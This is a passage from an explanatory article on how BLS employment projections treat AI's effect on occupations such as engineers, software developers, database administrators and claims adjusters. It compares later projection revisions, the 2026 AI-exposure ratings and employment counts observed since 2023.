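AI can help civil engineers fit mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems to local building codes with fewer errors and redesigns. Aerospace engineers can use it to design aircraft and predict when parts will need maintenance. Electrical and electronics engineers can use it to design chips and circuits. Machovec and colleagues still expect employment in all these occupations to grow faster than average.

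The February 2025 article cites the approval that professional engineers must give and quality-control rules for passenger aircraft, but most of its case concerns demand for what engineers build. Electrical engineers, for instance, are needed to modernize the grid and design electric vehicles. In the list for 2024–34, BLS gives only demand-related reasons for civil, aerospace, electrical and electronics engineers, such as public infrastructure projects and the government's interest in space. BLS doesn't mention AI in any of those entries.

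Machovec and colleagues expect AI to raise engineers' productivity by about as much as software and other technology did in earlier decades. Past employment trends already include gains of that size, so a projection that continues those trends needs no adjustment for AI. If AI turns out to be much more useful to engineers than earlier design software was, the projection will be too high.

The evidence for technicians is weaker. The economists illustrate AI's effect on aerospace engineering technologists and technicians with tools for aircraft and avionics mechanics, who belong to different occupations. BLS's 2024–34 list has a more relevant reason for growth: new products such as small satellites and drones need testing to meet federal aviation rules.

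BLS projects 3.0 percent growth for electrical and electronic engineering technicians, about a third of the engineers' 9.1 percent, though Machovec and colleagues give the same explanation for both. A likely reason for the gap is that BLS, in the later list, lowers the technicians' share of jobs in four manufacturing industries because robots and other automation make assembly and testing more efficient. Older kinds of automation may therefore be slowing growth in these jobs more than generative AI is.

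The article also covers computer hardware engineers, for whom AI saves the most time in debugging, but leaves them out of its tables. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), a short summary from March of that year, lists 84,100 jobs for them in 2023 and projected growth of 7.2 percent. Adding them to the other 17 occupations leaves the overall growth rate at 9.8 percent.

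### Larger effects outside the four groups

The 17 occupations are only examples, so their combined growth isn't an estimate of AI's effect on employment. Machovec and colleagues expect the clearest effects in two other occupations: medical transcriptionists, projected to decline 4.7 percent, and customer service representatives, projected to decline 5.0 percent.

Those percentage declines are close to the decline for claims adjusters and much smaller than the decline for auto damage appraisers. But customer service is a far larger occupation, with 2.8 million jobs in 2024 according to BLS. A 5 percent decline from that level would be about 140,000 jobs, more than seven times the combined loss in the three declining occupations that the article examines in detail.

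## How the projections have held up since

BLS has published two sets of projections since the one that Machovec and colleagues describe, for 2024–34 and, on August 27, 2026, for 2025–35. The 2024–34 set has lower figures for most of the case studies. The table below lists all 17 occupations except lawyers, with the largest cuts first. The 2024–34 figures come from the BLS table for that decade and, for paralegals, from *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026).

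| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Projected change, 2024–34 | Revision, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrators | +8.2% | −0.7% | −8.9 |
| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | +9.6% | −7.5 |
| Financial and investment analysts | +9.5% | +5.7% | −3.8 |
| Budget analysts | +3.9% | +1.0% | −2.9 |
| Electronics engineers, except computer | +9.1% | +6.2% | −2.9 |
| Electrical engineering technologists and technicians | +3.0% | +0.6% | −2.4 |
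| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | −2.1 |
| Database architects | +10.8% | +8.7% | −2.1 |
| Electrical engineers | +9.1% | +7.2% | −1.9 |
| Civil engineers | +6.5% | +5.0% | −1.5 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% | −1.0 |
| **All occupations** | **+4.0%** | **+3.1%** | **−0.9** |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.1% | −0.7 |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | −4.4% | −0.5 |
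| Aerospace engineers | +6.0% | +6.1% | +0.1 |
| Aerospace engineering technologists and technicians | +7.9% | +8.1% | +0.2 |
| Auto damage appraisers | −9.2% | −8.2% | +1.0 |

AI doesn't explain all of these cuts, because the average for all occupations fell too. BLS attributes the slow growth in total employment mainly to an aging population and slower labor force growth. The cut for paralegals is about what the lower average alone would produce, and the cuts for claims adjusters and credit analysts are smaller. The average rose again in the 2025–35 projections, to 3.5 percent.

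Projections for individual occupations also changed about as much before the article as after it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2022–32 has figures for every occupation above except paralegals. The projections for those 15 occupations changed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, up or down, between that set and the article's, and by 2.6 points between the article's set and the next. Ten of the 15 projections rose in the first revision, and 12 fell in the second. The projection for electrical engineers went from 4.2 to 9.1 to 7.2 percent.

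The projections for personal financial advisors show how loosely BLS's published reasons are tied to its numbers. BLS projected growth of 12.8 percent for 2022–32, 17.1 percent for 2023–33 and 9.6 percent for 2024–34. It gave the same argument about older clients and robo-advisors for the last two projections, yet the projected gain fell from 55,000 jobs to 31,200.

BLS has lowered its growth projection for software developers three times in a row, from 25.7 percent for 2022–32 to 17.9, then 15.8, and now 10 percent for 2025–35. It now projects about 1,893,000 developers in 2035, roughly 103,000 fewer than the article's projection for 2033. Its growth projection for software testers has also fallen each time, from 20.3 percent to 11.8, 10.0 and now 6 percent.

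The public explanation doesn't account for the latest cut. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) career guide page, gives only reasons for growth, such as new AI products and spending on computer security. A BLS factsheet from the same day lists computer and mathematical occupations among the groups where AI-related changes are concentrated, and says staff made some of the changes by adjusting or removing factors already in the projections. BLS may therefore have lowered its existing assumption about demand for software without adding one about automation.

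### The database administrator reversal

In its 2026 release, BLS suggests that readers pay more attention to the direction and relative size of a projected change than to its exact value. Of the 16 occupations in the table, only database administrators had a projection that changed direction.

For both administrators and architects, Machovec and colleagues had expected demand from cloud computing and from companies preparing their data for AI to outweigh the labor that AI saves.

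For 2024–34, BLS instead lowers administrators' share of jobs in every industry. It classifies the change as both occupational substitution and capital/labor substitution, so it expects administrators to lose work to other people as well as to software. A BLS staff presentation on the same projections links the two by explaining that AI assistance allows people in other occupations to do some database management. BLS also expects productivity gains to have more effect on occupations that involve less design and abstract thinking, so they should affect administrators, who mostly keep databases running, more than the architects who design them.

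The presentation still lists poor data infrastructure as a reason for companies to hire, and BLS still projects healthy growth for architects, but BLS changed its view of who would get the work. A company that needs its data reorganized could hire an administrator, an architect or a developer with an AI tool, and the original argument gave no reason to expect all of these occupations to benefit.

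The explanation changed again in August 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Database Administrators and Architects* projects that employment of administrators will fall from 75,000 in 2025 to 74,900 in 2035. It attributes the weak outlook to cloud computing, which allows fewer administrators to serve more companies, and to administrators moving into other roles. It mentions AI only as a reason to hire architects. The February 2025 article had treated cloud computing as a factor supporting administrators' employment.

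The change is modest. In the article's projections, administrators' share of all US jobs rises by about 4 percent of its starting value over the decade, and in the next set it falls by nearly 4 percent. On the scale BLS once published, even a "small" adjustment was 10 percent. But someone choosing a career would have read in February 2025 that the occupation would grow twice as fast as average, and then in the next set of projections that it would shrink.

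### The 2026 exposure categories

With the 2025–35 projections, BLS also began publishing a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI: low, moderate, high or very high. It bases the rating on five outside sources, including three theoretical estimates of what AI could do and two that use records of what people ask AI to do.

| Source | Kind | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Theoretical | How closely ten applications of AI relate to the abilities a job requires |
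| Eloundou and colleagues | Theoretical | Whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Theoretical | The same question, answered by the older AI model GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic | Observed | Work tasks for which people and software use Claude |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, at Microsoft | Observed | Work activities for which people use Copilot, allowing for how well it does them |

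The scores are on different scales, so BLS first converts each one to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score in that source. Eloundou and colleagues publish six versions of their score, and BLS uses the median of the six ranks. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so BLS predicts the missing ranks (211 of 4,155) from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

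It then calculates two medians for each occupation, one from its theoretical exposure ranks and one from its observed exposure ranks. Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 and observed ranks of 0.80 and 0.40. Its theoretical median is 0.70, the middle value, and its observed median is 0.60, halfway between the two. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 831 occupations into four groups based on these two medians.

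Combining five sources should make the rating less sensitive to the quirks of any one, but the sources overlap. Eisfeldt and colleagues use Eloundou and colleagues' framework, and the Anthropic measure counts only tasks that AI could speed up according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. An error in those ratings can therefore affect both medians. The theoretical median also tends to fall closer to the two similar measures when Felten and colleagues' measure differs from them.

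Because the exposure categories are based on percentile ranks, they wouldn't change if AI became much better at every occupation's work but the occupations stayed in the same order. BLS warns that the categories are relative, that they don't distinguish between automating a job and assisting the person who does it, and that an exposure category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline".

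### Employment since 2023

Two years of data are too few to judge a ten-year projection, but they show whether employment has so far moved in the projected direction. BLS's career guide gives 2025 job counts for five of the article's occupations, including the two insurance occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs in 2024 | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 | +10% |
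| Database architects | 61,400 | 66,900 | 69,500 | +9% |
| Database administrators | 80,500 | 78,000 | 75,000 | 0% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 345,200 | 356,100 | 376,100 | −5% |
| Auto damage appraisers | 10,500 | 9,200 | 13,500 | −9% |

The article projected that software developer employment would grow more than four times as fast as total employment, but in two years it grew at about the same rate, 1.5 percent. The number of database architects has already risen by more than BLS expected for the whole decade to 2033. The number of database administrators has fallen by 5,500, and the two database occupations together have grown by only 1.8 percent. That fits the later explanation that administrators' work is moving to other roles.

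Employment of claims adjusters rose by 9 percent, although they were the article's clearest case for job losses. BLS still projects a decline, but each new projection starts from a higher level. It now expects 355,500 adjusters in 2035, more than there were in 2023.

The figures for auto damage appraisers are a reason to be careful with all of these comparisons. Employment in the occupation is unlikely to have fallen by 12 percent in one year and then risen by 47 percent in the next. The counts rest largely on the OEWS survey, and BLS cautions against using that survey to compare years. It designed the survey to describe the mix of jobs at one point in time, and each year's estimates combine about three years of responses. Estimates for small occupations can change sharply for statistical reasons, and a sudden change in a large occupation may take several years to appear fully in the data.

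### The 18 flagged occupations

The same caution applies to the best-known check on BLS's judgments about AI. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, employment in 18 occupations that BLS had linked to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. One of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, is growing quickly along with healthcare. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 percent, its second straight annual decline.

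The list comes from BLS's November 2024 overview of the 2023–33 projections, by Javier Colato, Lindsey Ice and Sofia Laycock. Machovec and colleagues cite that overview for the occupations BLS already expected AI to affect, and present their own case studies mostly as additions to it. The 18 occupations on the list are therefore a test of BLS's more confident judgments. They are not the same 18 occupations as in BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), half of which BLS expects to grow.

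BLS seems to have been right about which occupations were at risk as a group, but some of the losses have come much faster than it projected.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2024–34 | Observed change | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | −4.8% | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −1.6% | −1.8% | May 2024 to May 2025 |
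| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, except technical | +0.3% | −2.3% | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | −6.2% | −26.2% | May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | −5.5% | −20.8% | May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Sales engineers | +5.5% | −13.2% | May 2022 to May 2025 |

The customer service row matters most because the occupation is so large. It lost 130,180 jobs in a year, or about 85 percent of the 153,700 that BLS projected it would lose over the decade from 2024. Bloomberg picked the occupations with the heaviest losses, so the table makes BLS look worse than a random sample would. BLS's method succeeded for medical secretaries. BLS expected AI to make their billing work more efficient, but thought demand for healthcare would more than make up for it.

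### How much of the change is due to AI

Employment in an exposed occupation can fall for reasons other than AI. Customer service jobs can move overseas, and employers cut back on office hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing groups of workers and looking at when the changes began.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare workers of different ages. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If that pattern is right, total employment in an occupation can look healthy while employers stop hiring beginners, and BLS's projections of total jobs would not show the change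 that matters most to a student.

However, Frank and colleagues found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026). Graduates from 2021 onward were also less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs. Something other than generative AI must have started the decline, though AI could have deepened it later.

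None of this evidence captures the full effect of recent AI systems. AI has become much more capable since June 2024, when Machovec and colleagues made their judgments, but the OEWS figures for the 18 occupations end in May 2025.
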